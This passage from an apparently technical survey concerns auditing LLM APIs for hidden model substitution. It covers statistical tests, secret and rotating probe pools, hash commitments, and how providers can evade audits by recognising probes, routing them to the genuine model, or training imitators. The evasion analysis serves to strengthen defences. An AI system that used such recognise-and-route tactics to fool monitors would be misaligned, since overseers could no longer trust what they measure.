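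The auditor can again estimate the substitution rate by dividing the observed increase in discrepancies by the increase that full substitution would cause. If there are several candidates for the substitute, each gives a different estimate, and the auditor reports the range. That range is useful only if the real substitute is among the candidates.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is enough

IRIS and *KBF* both fix the number of probes in advance. An auditor would often prefer to stop early if the first few answers look suspicious, or to continue if the result is borderline. With an ordinary test, this increases the false alarm rate, because every extra look at the data gives an honest provider's results another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

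Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, tested their own version of the IRIS interval for the substitution rate by checking it after every answer, up to 300 answers. The interval was meant to miss the true rate 10% of the time, but it missed it at some point in as many as 70% of runs.

Their alternative, published in October 2026, works like a series of bets. The auditor considers every substitution rate from 0% to 100% in steps of one point and keeps a balance for each, starting at 1. When an answer arrives, the auditor simulates ten more answers for each candidate rate by mixing fresh replies from the claimed model and the substitute. A scoring function $T$ gives high scores to answers that are more likely under the current best guess than under the candidate. The auditor then multiplies the candidate's balance by

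$$F=\frac{11\,T(y)}{T(y)+\sum_{j=1}^{10}T(y_j)}$$

where $y$ is the service's answer and $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$ are the simulated ones. If the candidate rate is correct, all 11 answers come from the same distribution. The real answer's share of the total score is then 1/11 on average, so $F$ averages 1 and the balance behaves like money in a fair game. A player who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check after every answer, rule out any rate whose balance reaches 10, and flag the service when that happens to the 0% rate. Waiting for a balance of 20 would lower the maximum false alarm rate to 5%.

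For example, suppose the auditor is testing the 0% rate and the ten simulated answers, all from the genuine model, score 1 each. If the service's answer scores 20, then $F=220/30$, or about 7.3. A second question with the same scores would bring the balance to about 54, and the auditor could rule out honest service. A poor scoring function makes the audit slower but doesn't cause more false alarms.

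Cortinovis and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 8B, with some answers coming instead from the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, using two of the IRIS prompts. When they asked for eight random digits, the median audit ruled out honest service after 16 probes at a 10% substitution rate and after five at 30%. A betting version of IRIS took 73 and 21 probes at the same rates.

This was an unusually easy pair. The smaller model gave the string 0123456789 in 95% of its replies, and the larger one never gave it in 28,000 calls. At a 10% substitution rate, that string has an even chance of appearing within the first seven probes, so almost any method that recognised it would detect the substitution quickly. The probe count also excludes the ten fresh reference replies that the method needs from each of the two models for every probe. To collect them, the auditor needs access to the substitute and has to know,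 or guess, which model it is.

### How far the results depend on the substitute

The improvement since 2025 comes partly from better statistics. Zhang and colleagues adapted the rank test described earlier to their random-output questions and compared it with IRIS on Qwen3 models of six sizes. At a 20% substitution rate with 32 probes, IRIS scored 0.995 and the rank test scored 0.631, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

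But the newer experiments also tested an easier problem. The main tests of IRIS, *KBF* and *SLICE* all mixed in a different model, whereas Cai and colleagues mixed in an 8-bit copy of the same one, so their negative result for that case still stands. The closest newer evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared 4-bit copies of small Qwen3 models with the 16-bit originals. With 16 random bits as the probe, the copy of the 4-billion-parameter model gave a tell every time, and the copy of the 0.6-billion-parameter model did so 35% of the time. They calculate that about 30 probes would detect the larger copy at a 10% substitution rate, but this leaves out honest tells. At an honest tell rate of 5%, the number would be closer to 100.

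Even when the substitute is a different model, detection can depend on which two models are involved. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) simulated partial substitution with a set of questions scored for accuracy. When Anthropic's Haiku replaced its larger model Opus on 25% of requests, the test flagged every simulated audit. When OpenAI's Luna replaced Astra on 25% of requests, the test flagged only 4% of audits, and when Luna replaced Astra on 10%, it flagged none. The test raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulations for each claimed model, so the low detection rates reflect a failure to detect the substitute rather than a badly set threshold. This is likely in part because the questions covered too little recent knowledge, on which the two OpenAI models might have differed more.

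Legitimate differences between hosts also make a low substitution rate harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues compared hosts serving the same open models, IRIS distinguished the hosts in 14 of 15 pairs. An auditor who used one host as the reference could therefore mistake another host's software for a small amount of substitution. *API-TAIL* separates the two by how they affect a batch of answers. A changed temperature or default prompt tends to shift how typical the whole batch is of the claimed model, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unaffected and adds a few that are unusual for that model under any permitted setting. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test at low substitution rates.

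### When routing isn't random

These calculations all assume that the provider chooses a model at random, independently for each request. In practice, consecutive requests may tend to go to the same model, for instance because a relay keeps each session on one model or switches models when its servers are busy. Eighty probes sent within a few minutes could then provide only a handful of independent observations.

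Zhang and colleagues simulated partial substitution, with Llama 3.1 8B answering 30% of requests for GPT-4o-mini. Power was 100% when each request was routed independently, 97% when the same model answered about four requests in a row, and 77% when it answered about 16. The false alarm rate didn't change, since an honest provider has only one model to route to. The estimates of $e$ were still right on average, but with the longest runs their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 35% of the time. Spreading the probes over many sessions and times of day reduces the problem.

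Routing that depends on the content of the request is a more serious problem. The substitution rate is then a function $e(x)$ of the request $x$, and the audit measures its average over the probes. Customers care about the average over their own requests, which can be very different. Suppose a provider sends all programming requests, and only those, to the substitute, and they make up 40% of its traffic. An audit that asks for random digits will estimate a rate of 0%, and sending more of the same probes will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. If the provider instead sends only very short requests to a small model, the same audit will estimate a rate near 100%, because its probes are very short, even if few customers are affected.

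A provider may route requests by content without trying to evade an audit, since sending easy requests to a cheaper model saves money. In the extreme case, every probe goes to the advertised model, so $e(x)=0$ for all of them. *KBF* warns that its estimates may not represent the provider's whole traffic if routing depends on content. An auditor can better estimate the substitution rate for a particular customer by drawing probes from the kinds of request that customer sends, but the result will apply only to those kinds of request.

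## What secret randomness protects when the provider knows the questions

A provider that wants to send every probe to the claimed model has to pick the probes out of its ordinary traffic. The simplest way is to keep a list of them, and auditors often publish one. Parikh prints all 96 of his questions, and Wu and colleagues released the exact text of their prompts. Keeping secret which of the published questions they will send doesn't help auditors, for reasons Wu and colleagues explained in August 2026.

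### Why a random draw from a public list fails

Let $S$ be the public list, $P$ the claimed model's answer distribution and $R$ the substitute's. The provider looks up each request $x$ in the list and answers according to

$$Q(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}P(y\mid x) & \text{if } x\in S\\ R(y\mid x) & \text{if } x\notin S\end{cases}$$

Every question the auditor can draw is in $S$, so the auditor receives only genuine answers. Any test will therefore flag this provider exactly as often as an honest one. An audit with a 2% false alarm rate has 2% power, however many probes it uses. The provider only has to look up each question when it arrives, so it doesn't need to predict which of the more than $10^{71}$ possible sets of 40 questions the auditor will draw from a list of 1,000.

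This evasion is cheap because a relay can forward the listed questions to the developer and pay about as much as the auditor would for the same answers. Parikh mentions that the provider could instead list the expected answers in a hidden prompt to the substitute, or train a cheaper model to answer these questions as the genuine one does.

### Four things an auditor can keep secret

| What the auditor keeps secret | What the provider must not know | Are stored answers enough? |
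|---|---|---|
| The choice of probes from the pool | Which questions are in the pool | Yes |
| The time and the account | Which requests come from the auditor | Yes, if the reference hasn't changed |
| The wording of a probe | That the new wording asks a known question | Sometimes |
| A new probe made from a secret seed | The seed, and how to recognise that type of question | No |

Choosing questions randomly and in secret helps when the provider knows only part of the pool. If it has learned 300 of 1,000 questions, a random draw of 40 will contain about 28 that it doesn't know. If the auditor always used the same 40, the provider might know all of them.

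The time and account matter because a provider can use them to detect an audit without looking at the questions. *KBF* assumes that a relay's routing may depend on the user's account and the timing of the request. A relay that knows the auditor's account can serve it the claimed model on every request, and one that knows the audit date can serve the claimed model that day. Ordinary-looking accounts and random times prevent this without requiring new reference answers, but they don't disguise a question the provider already knows.

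Changing the wording defeats a search for exact matches. *KBF* tested four alternative formats on five models, including one in which GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the questions in natural language. Each format caught all ten substitutions, with no false alarms in five trials. The recorded boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane was the same in the fill-in-the-blank format and the direct question. But *KBF* collected new reference answers for each format, so the experiment doesn't show that the original answers would have been enough. For a question of taste, such as naming a colour, new wording could easily change how often the model gives each answer. Rewording is also weak protection for a factual question, because a provider can search requests for "hexamethyldisilazane".

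The auditor can also generate a completely new probe from a seed, a secret random number that determines the questions. Wu and colleagues did something similar in their 500-token test, where each run used a fresh nonce (a random value used only once). The provider couldn't prepare answers in advance. Because the researchers couldn't either, they needed access to the genuine model afterwards and sent it 10,000 requests per service to score the text.

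Wu and colleagues point out that the provider can still inspect a fresh question when it arrives. If every probe asks for a random choice among some digits, the provider can send all such requests to the genuine model, whichever digits they contain. A nonce prevents the provider from storing answers in advance but not from recognising the type of question.

An auditor can write new probes only for models that are still available. Three models became unavailable on OpenRouter before Parikh had collected all eight answers to any question, so he had to drop them from his panel. After a developer retires a closed model, an outside auditor can use up the existing pool of probes but can't add to it.

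### How a secret pool wears out

If the pool is secret, the provider has no list of test questions to start with. Wu and colleagues argue that secrecy only delays the attack, because the questions can leak, the provider can observe them over repeated audits, or it can reconstruct a similar set.

Repeated audits expose the pool of questions even if the provider never works out which requests are probes. The provider can store a short code for every request and send any exact repeat to the genuine model. Customers probably don't often send the same long message twice, so this would cost the provider little.

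Suppose the pool contains 1,000 probes and each audit draws 40 at random, whether or not they have been used before. The provider remembers every request, answers repeats with the genuine model and uses the substitute for everything else. Each answer from the substitute has a 50% chance of containing a tell, independently of the others. The genuine model's answers never contain one, so a single tell is enough to flag the service.

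Each audit leaves a given probe unused with probability 96%. After $k$ audits, the expected share of the pool that the provider hasn't seen is

$$u_k=0.96^k$$

Each probe in the next audit then produces a tell with probability $u_k/2$, so the chance that the audit misses the substitution is about

$$(1-u_k/2)^{40}$$

| Audits already run | Share of pool seen | New probes in the next audit | Chance of missing the substitution |
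|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40 | less than one in a trillion |
| 25 | 64% | 14 | less than 0.1% |
| 50 | 87% | 5 | 7% |
| 75 | 95% | 2 | 39% |
| 100 | 98% | fewer than 1 | 71% |

The audit works well for a long time and then fails quickly. The auditor may not notice, because a provider that has learned the questions produces the same results as an honest one.

The question pool stays useful for fewer audits if the genuine model sometimes gives tells too. If it gives a tell in 2% of its replies, the auditor has to require at least three tells before raising an alarm to keep the false alarm rate below 5%. The chance of missing the substitution after 50 audits then rises from 7% to about 35%.

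Tests that repeat a question within one audit are more vulnerable. Wu and colleagues send each of 12 prompts 50 times in their single-token test. A provider could answer exact repeats with the genuine model and use the substitute for only the first copy of each prompt, or 12 of the 600 requests. The rank test and the factual questions in *KBF* are less vulnerable because they can use a different question each time.

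A developer suspected of replacing its own closed model has a further advantage because it saw every probe in the pool before the first audit, when it supplied the answers for the reference record. To avoid using questions the developer has seen, the auditor would have to reword them, and could then no longer be sure that the recorded answers still applied.

### Retiring and renewing probes

The auditor can avoid this decline by never sending the same probe twice. With 40 probes per audit, a pool of 1,000 lasts for 25 audits, each as powerful as the first.

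But the auditor needs far fewer than 40 unseen probes in this example. Ten would miss the substitution only 0.1% of the time. If the genuine model gives tells in 2% of its replies, the auditor can flag a service after two tells out of ten, which gives a false alarm rate of 1.6% and misses 1.1% of substitutions. By retiring used probes, the auditor gets 100 such audits from the same pool and sends a quarter as many requests in each.

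Partial substitution uses up the pool much faster. In the previous section's example, detecting a 10% substitution rate took 59 probes when the claimed model never gave tells and about 350 when it gave them in 5% of replies. A pool of 1,000 would last for 16 such audits in the first case and two in the second.

An auditor who checks several providers can keep a separate list of used questions for each, because a question that one provider has seen may still be new to another. However, two providers may relay their requests to the same host, and providers could share the questions they have collected. A published question is no longer secret from any provider.

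Eventually the auditor needs new probes. *KBF* makes factual questions cheap to produce, and advises auditors to keep the question pool private and rotate it between audits. The researchers spent \$7.07 on 3,696 questions for six flagship models. The 724 questions for Claude Opus 4.6 cost \$2.06, so 200 new ones for that model would cost about 57 cents.

New probes also keep the reference record up to date. In the original experiment, all 16 models still matched their records after seven weeks. By week nine, Qwen3.5-397B's discrepancy rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the researchers found the same change on the developer's own API.

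The supply of good questions is limited, though, and the software stops searching a subject when repeated searches find no more usable facts. The software is also public, so a provider could run it on the same model and get many of the same questions, since the model itself proposes them. An auditor can estimate this risk by running the search twice. If the two sets share half their questions, a provider's own search would probably find about half of the auditor's pool. *KBF* lets auditors add their own subjects, which should reduce the overlap.

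Parikh proposes a rotating secret reserve of one-word questions. He hasn't tested it, but his results give some reason to expect it to work. In 20 random draws of 40 questions, accuracy ranged only from 89% to 94%, so the method doesn't depend on a few special questions. But all the draws came from the same 66 published questions, and new ones might be less informative. Adding 40 new questions would also require 30,080 replies, with eight answers per question from each of the 94 models, although a test against only the claimed model would need 320 reference replies.

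Parikh suggests the reserve as a defence against a provider that sends the known questions to the genuine model. It should also help against an answer key, which can't contain answers to questions the provider has never seen. It might not expose a fine-tuned imitation, which could have learned tendencies of the genuine model that extend beyond the known questions.

### Letting others check a secret audit

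Secrecy makes an audit harder for other people to check. Parikh says one advantage of his method is that anyone can read the answers behind a verdict, and he published both the questions and the transcripts. When the pool of questions is private, outsiders have to trust that the auditor chose the questions fairly.

The choice of probes can change the result completely. Suppose an honest service disagrees with the record on 5% of a 1,000-probe pool, or 50 probes. A dishonest auditor could report 40 of those as the whole audit, and the service would appear to have failed every question.

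An auditor can prevent this suspicion by committing to the draw beforehand and revealing it later. This relies on a cryptographic hash, which turns any text into a short code called a digest. It isn't practical to recover an unpredictable text from its digest or to find a second text with the same one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor numbers the probes in the pool. For each one, the auditor publishes a digest of the question, its recorded answers and a random string called a salt.
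2. The auditor chooses a secret seed and publishes its digest, along with the number of probes, the test and the threshold.
3. The auditor uses the seed to draw the probes and runs the audit.
4. The auditor reveals the seed, the drawn probes with their recorded answers and salts, and the service's replies.

Anyone can then check the digests, repeat the draw and recalculate the result, while the unused probes remain secret. Without the salts, a provider could guess likely questions and answers, hash them and look for matches. The published digests for 1,000 probes take up only 32 kilobytes. The drawn probes become public at the end, so the auditor has to retire them, which is a good idea anyway.

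*KBF* uses salted digests for a different purpose, to label the eleven relay platforms it audited without naming them. Each label shows only eight characters of the digest. An auditor committing to a seed should publish the whole digest, because someone free to choose the salt could match eight characters after about four billion attempts, which a computer can do easily.

Even with a commitment, the auditor could cheat by trying many seeds privately and committing to one that draws unfavourable questions. To prevent this, the auditor can announce that the draw will combine the secret seed with a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's lottery result. The auditor can't predict that number, and the provider still doesn't know the seed. An auditor could also run several audits and reveal only the worst, so every commitment should count as an audit that the auditor has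 to report.

The auditor could still invent the service's replies, since the digests prove only which questions and recorded answers the auditor had beforehand. A sceptic can repeat the audit with the revealed questions, but by then the provider may know them. An audit by a second auditor with another secret pool is a better check.

### Earlier work on checking outsourced computation

Similar problems arise when people send computing work to machines they don't control. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for signals from extraterrestrial life, sent every task to two volunteers and compared the results. Goodrich (2009), in *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations*, cites the project's director as saying that dealing with cheaters, about 1% of users, took half of its resources. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems*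 introduced an alternative called spot-checking, which adds only a fraction of the original work.

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed a secret test for workers who search a large range of inputs for one that produces a target output. The supervisor picks some inputs from the range, calculates their outputs and adds those outputs, called ringers, to the list of targets. The worker has to report every match and can't tell which targets are ringers. If there are 20 ringers, a worker who searches only 90% of the range has a 12% chance of finding them all.

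Szajda, Lawson and Owen, in *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, extended the method to other kinds of work. They require that workers can't distinguish the planted items from other data, no matter how many tasks they complete. This can be difficult. For example, if the task is to find short routes between cities, a supervisor who asks for routes of certain exact lengths reveals which results are ringers. The supervisor can hide them by asking for every route below a certain length instead. A reused probe pool fails the requirement, because a provider that answers enough requests will see the same questions again.

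Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, developed ways for a customer to check that an online storage service can still return a file in full. Rass, in *Dynamic Proofs of Retrievability from Chameleon-Hashes*, divides such methods into bounded-use schemes, which allow a limited number of checks, and unbounded-use schemes. A recorded probe pool is a bounded-use scheme. Some storage schemes are unbounded-use because the customer can verify the response to any new challenge with a short secret key. No such key exists for recorded questions, because only the genuine model can supply its answer to a new question.

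Other methods check some of the real work instead of planting tests. In *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022), a customer sends a random sample of its inputs to a second party and compares the results with the contractor's. If the contractor cheats on 10% of the inputs, 44 samples give a 99% chance of catching it. The contractor can't prepare for the check if the customer chooses the samples after receiving the results. Goodrich uses this order in one of his methods, where workers commit to their answers before the supervisor sends copies of the tasks to other workers.

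A language-model customer could do the same by keeping its ordinary requests and answers, choosing some at random afterwards and sending those requests to the genuine model. The provider couldn't recognise the probes, because the customer wouldn't choose them until after the answers had arrived. In ordinary computation, one wrong result is enough to expose a cheat, but a genuine model's answers vary, so the customer would need a statistical test such as the rank test, which uses 100 reference answers for each prompt. This check can't use a record made in advance, so the genuine model must still be available afterwards.

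## When the provider can recognise a test and route it to the genuine model

A provider may recognise a question as a test even if it has never seen that question before. The more the auditor's requests differ from other users' requests, the better the provider can route them to the genuine model.

### A limit on recognition

Wu and colleagues describe selective routing, in which the provider uses a classifier to label each request as a likely probe or ordinary traffic. The provider sends likely probes to the genuine model and ordinary traffic to the substitute. Let $b$ be the share of probes that the classifier catches and $c$ the share of ordinary requests that it flags by mistake. The provider wants a high $b$, but also a low $c$ because it pays the price of the genuine model for every flagged request.

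However good the classifier is, there is a limit to how far $b$ can exceed $c$. Let $A(x)$ be the probability that a probe is the request $x$, and $U(x)$ the probability that an ordinary request is. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$d=\frac12\sum_x\left|A(x)-U(x)\right|$$

It is 0 if probes and ordinary requests have the same distribution, and 1 if no request could be both. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions can give to any one set of requests. The requests that the provider flags are one such set, with probability $b$ among probes and $c$ among ordinary requests, so

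$$b-c\le d$$

The substitute answers every probe that the provider misses. Its share of the probes is therefore

$$1-b\ \ge\ 1-c-d$$

Suppose a provider can distinguish only three kinds of request. Ordinary traffic is 60% programming, 39% writing and 1% random digits, while an auditor's probes are 50%, 40% and 10%. The differences are 10, 1 and 9 percentage points, so $d$ is half their sum, or 0.1. If the provider flags requests for digits, it catches 10% of the probes and 1% of ordinary requests. If it flags writing too, it catches 50% of the probes and 40% of ordinary requests. No rule can make the gap between these two rates larger than 10 points.

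Suppose the provider is willing to flag 2% of ordinary requests, so $c=0.02$. If $d=0.9$, it can catch at most 92% of the probes, and the substitute answers at least 8%. If $d=0.1$, it can catch at most 12%, and the substitute answers at least 88%. Suppose also that half of the substitute's answers are tells and the genuine model never gives one. For a 95% chance of seeing a tell, the auditor then needs at most 74 probes in the first case and at most six in the second.

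The provider can also catch more probes by flagging more ordinary requests. To catch every probe, it has to send at least a share $1-d$ of ordinary requests to the genuine model. That minimum is 10% when $d=0.9$, so the provider keeps most of its savings, but it rises to 90% when $d=0.1$, which leaves little reason to substitute.

At $d=1$, a provider can in principle recognise every probe without flagging any customer. A test based on the answers then detects substitution no more often than it raises false alarms, as with a public question list. *KBF* states that its method offers no guarantee against perfect recognition, and Wu and colleagues say the same of theirs.

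At $d=0$, the provider flags probes and ordinary requests as tests at the same rate. It can't send a larger share of the probes to the genuine model than if it chose requests at random, so the auditor can detect the substitution in the same way as random mixing.

The provider may still be able to send the substitute those requests on which it is hard to distinguish from the claimed model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their rank test against an attacker that knows the method and reroutes the prompts likely to produce unusual scores to the genuine model. The substitute would receive just as many probes, but fewer of its answers would reveal the substitution. If the probes were like ordinary traffic, customers would also get the genuine model on the requests where the test could best detect a difference.

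An auditor can't measure $d$ because only the provider sees its own traffic. The auditor can build a classifier and test it on a public sample of ordinary requests, but $b-c$ then only estimates a lower bound on $d$. The probes are conspicuous if the classifier can pick them out, but its failure to do so may only mean that it is a poor classifier.

How much a test differs from ordinary requests also depends on everything the provider can see, including the account, the time and the settings. Zhu and colleagues use realistic prompts but limit each answer to 30 tokens, and a customer who asks for help with an essay rarely wants the answer to stop there. An auditor could request the full answer and score only the beginning, but would have to pay for the rest.

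### Why a series of probes is easier to recognise

A single odd request is weak evidence about the sender, but a provider can look at everything an account has sent. In the example above, 10% of the auditor's requests and 1% of ordinary requests are for random digits. Suppose the provider waits until an account has sent 50 requests and flags it if at least three were for digits. If requests are independent, this rule flags 89% of auditors' accounts and 1.4% of ordinary ones, a gap of about 87 percentage points, compared with 9 for a single request.

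If each request contributes a distance $d$, the distance between two series of $n$ independent requests can be as large as

$$d_n\le 1-(1-d)^n$$

At $d=0.1$, this limit is 10% for one request, 65% for ten and more than 99% for 50. Real accounts are harder to classify than this calculation assumes. For example, a customer testing a game might ask for random digits all day, and the provider would flag that account by mistake.

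Cai and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated provider could substitute less often when it sees signs of an audit, such as repeated prompts or known benchmark questions. Once it recognises an auditor's account, it could send even that account's most ordinary requests to the genuine model. The first few answers to each account are therefore likely to be the most informative, and pooling them with hundreds of later ones may hide evidence of substitution.

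Spreading the probes over many accounts means that each account sends fewer. An account with real use is also less suspicious than one that sends only tests. For a business that makes 1,000 requests a day, five probes would be 0.5% of the total. However, a provider that examines each request separately can still recognise a request for random digits.

### Concealment against power

Probes that reveal more about a model tend to look less like ordinary requests. The table compares two made-up types of probe. It assumes that the claimed model never gives a tell, meaning an answer that exposes the substitute, and that the provider flags 2% of ordinary requests as tests. The last two rows show how many probes are needed for a 95% chance of detecting the substitute.

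| | Conspicuous probe | Ordinary-looking probe |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ordinary traffic | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a substitute's answer is a tell | 90% | 10% |
| Probes needed if the provider ignores audits | 2 | 29 |
| Probes needed if the provider recognises audits as well as it can | 332 | 37 |

The conspicuous probe needs far fewer requests when the provider isn't looking for tests, but when the provider is looking, the ordinary-looking probe needs about a ninth as many as the conspicuous one, even though each answer reveals less. These figures treat each probe separately, which assumes the auditor has spread the probes over enough accounts to hide the series.

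Requests for random digits or bits are among the easier tests for a provider to recognise, but they are also very informative. Zhang and colleagues could tell six Qwen3 models apart with 93% accuracy from a single string of 16 random bits. Across 17 commercial and open models, they reached 68% accuracy from a single string of eight digits.

Ordinary text usually contains much less information per answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Wikipedia continuations that Gao and colleagues had collected from nine hosts of the same Llama models. It identified the right host 13% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model and 9% for the 8-billion-parameter one, while guessing would be right 11% of the time. This task was harder because the hosts all claimed to run the same model. Gao and colleagues' test does find differences by pooling many answers.

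Some probes are even easier to spot than random digits. *KBF* describes methods that optimise a string of characters until it makes one particular model give a chosen reply. These requests look nothing like normal traffic, so a relay could easily refuse them or forward them to the genuine model.

A single one-word question is more plausible, because a customer might well ask for the name of a bird. But Parikh's method needs dozens of answers, and 40 requests that each end with "Reply with one word only" form an obvious pattern.

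Obscure factual questions can look even more ordinary. *KBF* lists resemblance to normal requests as one of four requirements for a good audit, and claims that its own questions meet it. It says that Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia continuations meet it too, but Zhu and colleagues include those among the probes that a provider could detect. Neither paper measures how often a classifier can separate the probes from real traffic.

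Customers rarely ask for the boiling points of ten obscure chemicals at once, so a provider can probably recognise the batches that *KBF* normally uses much more easily than a single question. The most natural of the reworded formats sends one plain question at a time and accepts a normal reply, so "about 79–80 °C" counts as 79.5. However, it needs up to ten times as many requests and a second model to extract the numbers.

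Sending the questions through a coding agent might hide them better. *KBF* did this with Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex, which add their own long instructions to every request. The method raised no false alarms in four trials, but none of them tested a substitute model. The paper presents this as a way to audit a model without direct API access, but it could also make a probe look like part of a normal session, at least until the provider reads the question.

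The rank test goes further by using real prompts, which Zhu and colleagues take from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They claim their method "avoids detectable query patterns". This is plausible for the wording of a single prompt, but a provider could look the prompts up in WildChat. Private prompts of the same kind would avoid this problem.

Tests that use natural prompts have less statistical power. The rank test rarely detects 8-bit copies, and its average power against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B was 39%, falling to 30% on maths problems.

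A customer's own past requests are the most ordinary probes. If the customer chooses them at random after the answers have arrived, as described in the previous section, they have the same distribution as the customer's other requests. The customer should test the original answers, because resending the requests would create exact repeats.

These requests are also the hardest to use. The customer didn't write them to separate models, and has only one answer to each. The customer may have to show confidential requests to another company to get the genuine model's answers. The test's power depends on what the customer asks. For example, the rank test was much weaker against the 4-bit Gemma copy on programming questions, so a software company might need far more answers than a company that runs a general chatbot. The result applies only to that customer, because a provider could treat other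 accounts differently.

### Disguising requests for random digits

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewording could hide IRIS's probes. They reworded a request for 16 random bits in four ways, such as asking the model to assign items to group A or B or to toss a coin. Then they trained a simple text classifier to recognise plain requests for random output.

The classifier flagged all 13 plain requests and three of the four disguised ones, missing only the one that asked for a nonce for a communication protocol. The 13 plain requests seem to be the same ones the classifier had learned from, so a perfect score on them isn't surprising. The researchers don't report what share of ordinary requests it flagged. The experiment therefore measures $b$ without $c$, but it shows that changing the words doesn't reliably hide a probe.

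The disguises didn't remove the differences between models. With eight replies to any one wording, the researchers could tell the six Qwen3 models apart at least 99% of the time, provided the reference answers were to the same wording. When the reference answers were to the plain request, accuracy fell to between 50% and 75%, compared with 17% for guessing. An auditor who rotates between wordings therefore needs a separate record for each.

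In a second experiment, on five commercial models from different developers, Zhang and colleagues also considered a provider that looks at the answer, since a reply containing only zeros and ones is unusual. This provider faces the same limit on recognition, because it learns nothing new about who sent the request from its own answer. For one disguise, the researchers asked the model to put the 16 bits inside a line of a device log so that the answer wouldn't be a bare string.

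| | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct model identified from one reply, all versions | 87% to 94% |
| Correct model identified from eight replies, all versions | 100% |
| Share flagged by the answer filter, bare probe and three disguises | 78% to 100% |
| Share flagged by the answer filter, bits inside a log line | 0% |
| Share flagged by the answer filter, ordinary traffic | 0% |

The answer filter missed the log line, and the earlier wording filter missed the nonce. The researchers argue that a provider would need both filters, and that an auditor could still get past them by combining a new story with an embedded answer. They conclude that auditors can keep evading fixed filters by changing how they disguise the test questions.

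That conclusion seems reasonable for filters as simple as these. But the experiments measured recognition and identification separately, and didn't include a full audit of a provider that used the filters to choose a model. The five models also came from different developers, which makes them easier to tell apart than closely related models. Zhang and colleagues call a provider that adapts and recognises the meaning of a request, whatever its wording, "the key open threat".

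Disguising the probes can also weaken them. For example, presenting the task as a software test made some models repeat themselves more. 16% of their strings were distinct, compared with 37% for the plain request. An auditor would need to check each disguise on the genuine model before relying on it.

An auditor who uses several wordings should keep the results for each wording separate. If a service matches the claimed model on plain requests for random bits but not on disguised ones, and each wording has its own valid reference, a likely explanation is that the provider recognises the plain requests and routes them to the genuine model. Pooling the answers would make the service appear to substitute another model only occasionally.

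Zhang and colleagues also propose adding a probe to a real task. The auditor would ask the model to begin its answer with a few random digits, and would send the same request to a trusted source for comparison. To recognise the test, a provider would have to notice the instruction inside an otherwise normal request. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested this, and the instruction could become a recognisable pattern if many auditors used it.

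Their paper is less cautious about publishing the exact prompts. It says its budget and routing results hold even when the provider knows the prompts, but those results assume that the provider doesn't act on this knowledge.

### When the substitute has learned to pass

A provider may not need to recognise the test. Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both report weaker models that were tuned to pass published tests. Ordinary-looking accounts and random timing don't help against such a model, because the provider can use it to answer everyone, including the auditor, and still pass.

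Recognition and imitation weaken an audit in different ways. If the claimed model gives tells at a rate $a$ and the substitute at a rate $q$, a provider that uses the substitute for every unflagged request raises the tell rate in the audit by

$$(1-b)(q-a)$$

When the provider recognises more probes, $b$ rises and fewer of them reach the substitute. The provider can also train the substitute to imitate the claimed model, which lowers $q$, so each probe that reaches the substitute gives the auditor less evidence. Suppose the claimed model gives tells in 5% of its replies and training cuts the substitute's rate from 50% to 8%. Even if the provider recognises none of the probes, the auditor needs about 720 of them, instead of about ten, for 95% power at a 5% false alarm rate.

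A fixed, published question set therefore becomes less useful over time for clearing a provider. A failure still shows that the service differs from the reference, but a provider could pass either by running the claimed model or by training a cheaper one on the test. As noted in the previous section, new questions of the same kind may not expose an imitation that has learned the claimed model's general tendencies. The auditor will then probably need a different kind of question and a new set of the genuine model's answers.

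## Evidence beyond the text of the answers

A substitute that has learned to give the claimed model's answers can still differ from it in ways that don't show in the text. It may split text into tokens differently, or give different probabilities to the words it doesn't choose. Some APIs already return numbers that reflect such differences. Stronger evidence would require the provider to change how it runs the service.

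Selective routing can defeat these signals too. To prevent this, a signal must cover ordinary answers as well as tests, and it must be hard for the provider to produce without running the claimed model.

### Log-probabilities

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a token. Some APIs return log-probabilities for the chosen token and the most likely alternatives, usually 5 to 20 of them. These values show part of the model's probability distribution, while the text of an answer is only one sample from it.

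In the earlier colour example, an auditor who saw only the text needed about 1,200 answers to detect a quantized copy. The log-probabilities of "blue", "green" and "teal" are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 for the genuine model and −0.42, −1.51 and −2.12 for the copy. If these numbers were exact, one response would be enough.

In practice they vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore compare averages. They send the single letter "x" several times, request one token of output, and average each token's log-probability. They do this for two services, or for one service on two dates, and calculate

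$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the two averages for token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens seen. In the colour example $S$ is 0.11. A permutation test then shows whether that is more than chance would produce.

The researchers tried this on five open models and 58 altered versions of each, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The table gives accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

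| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | \$0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | \$332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | \$146 |

The log-probability test reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing reliably detected deletion only when half of the weights were missing. The experiment didn't include quantized copies.

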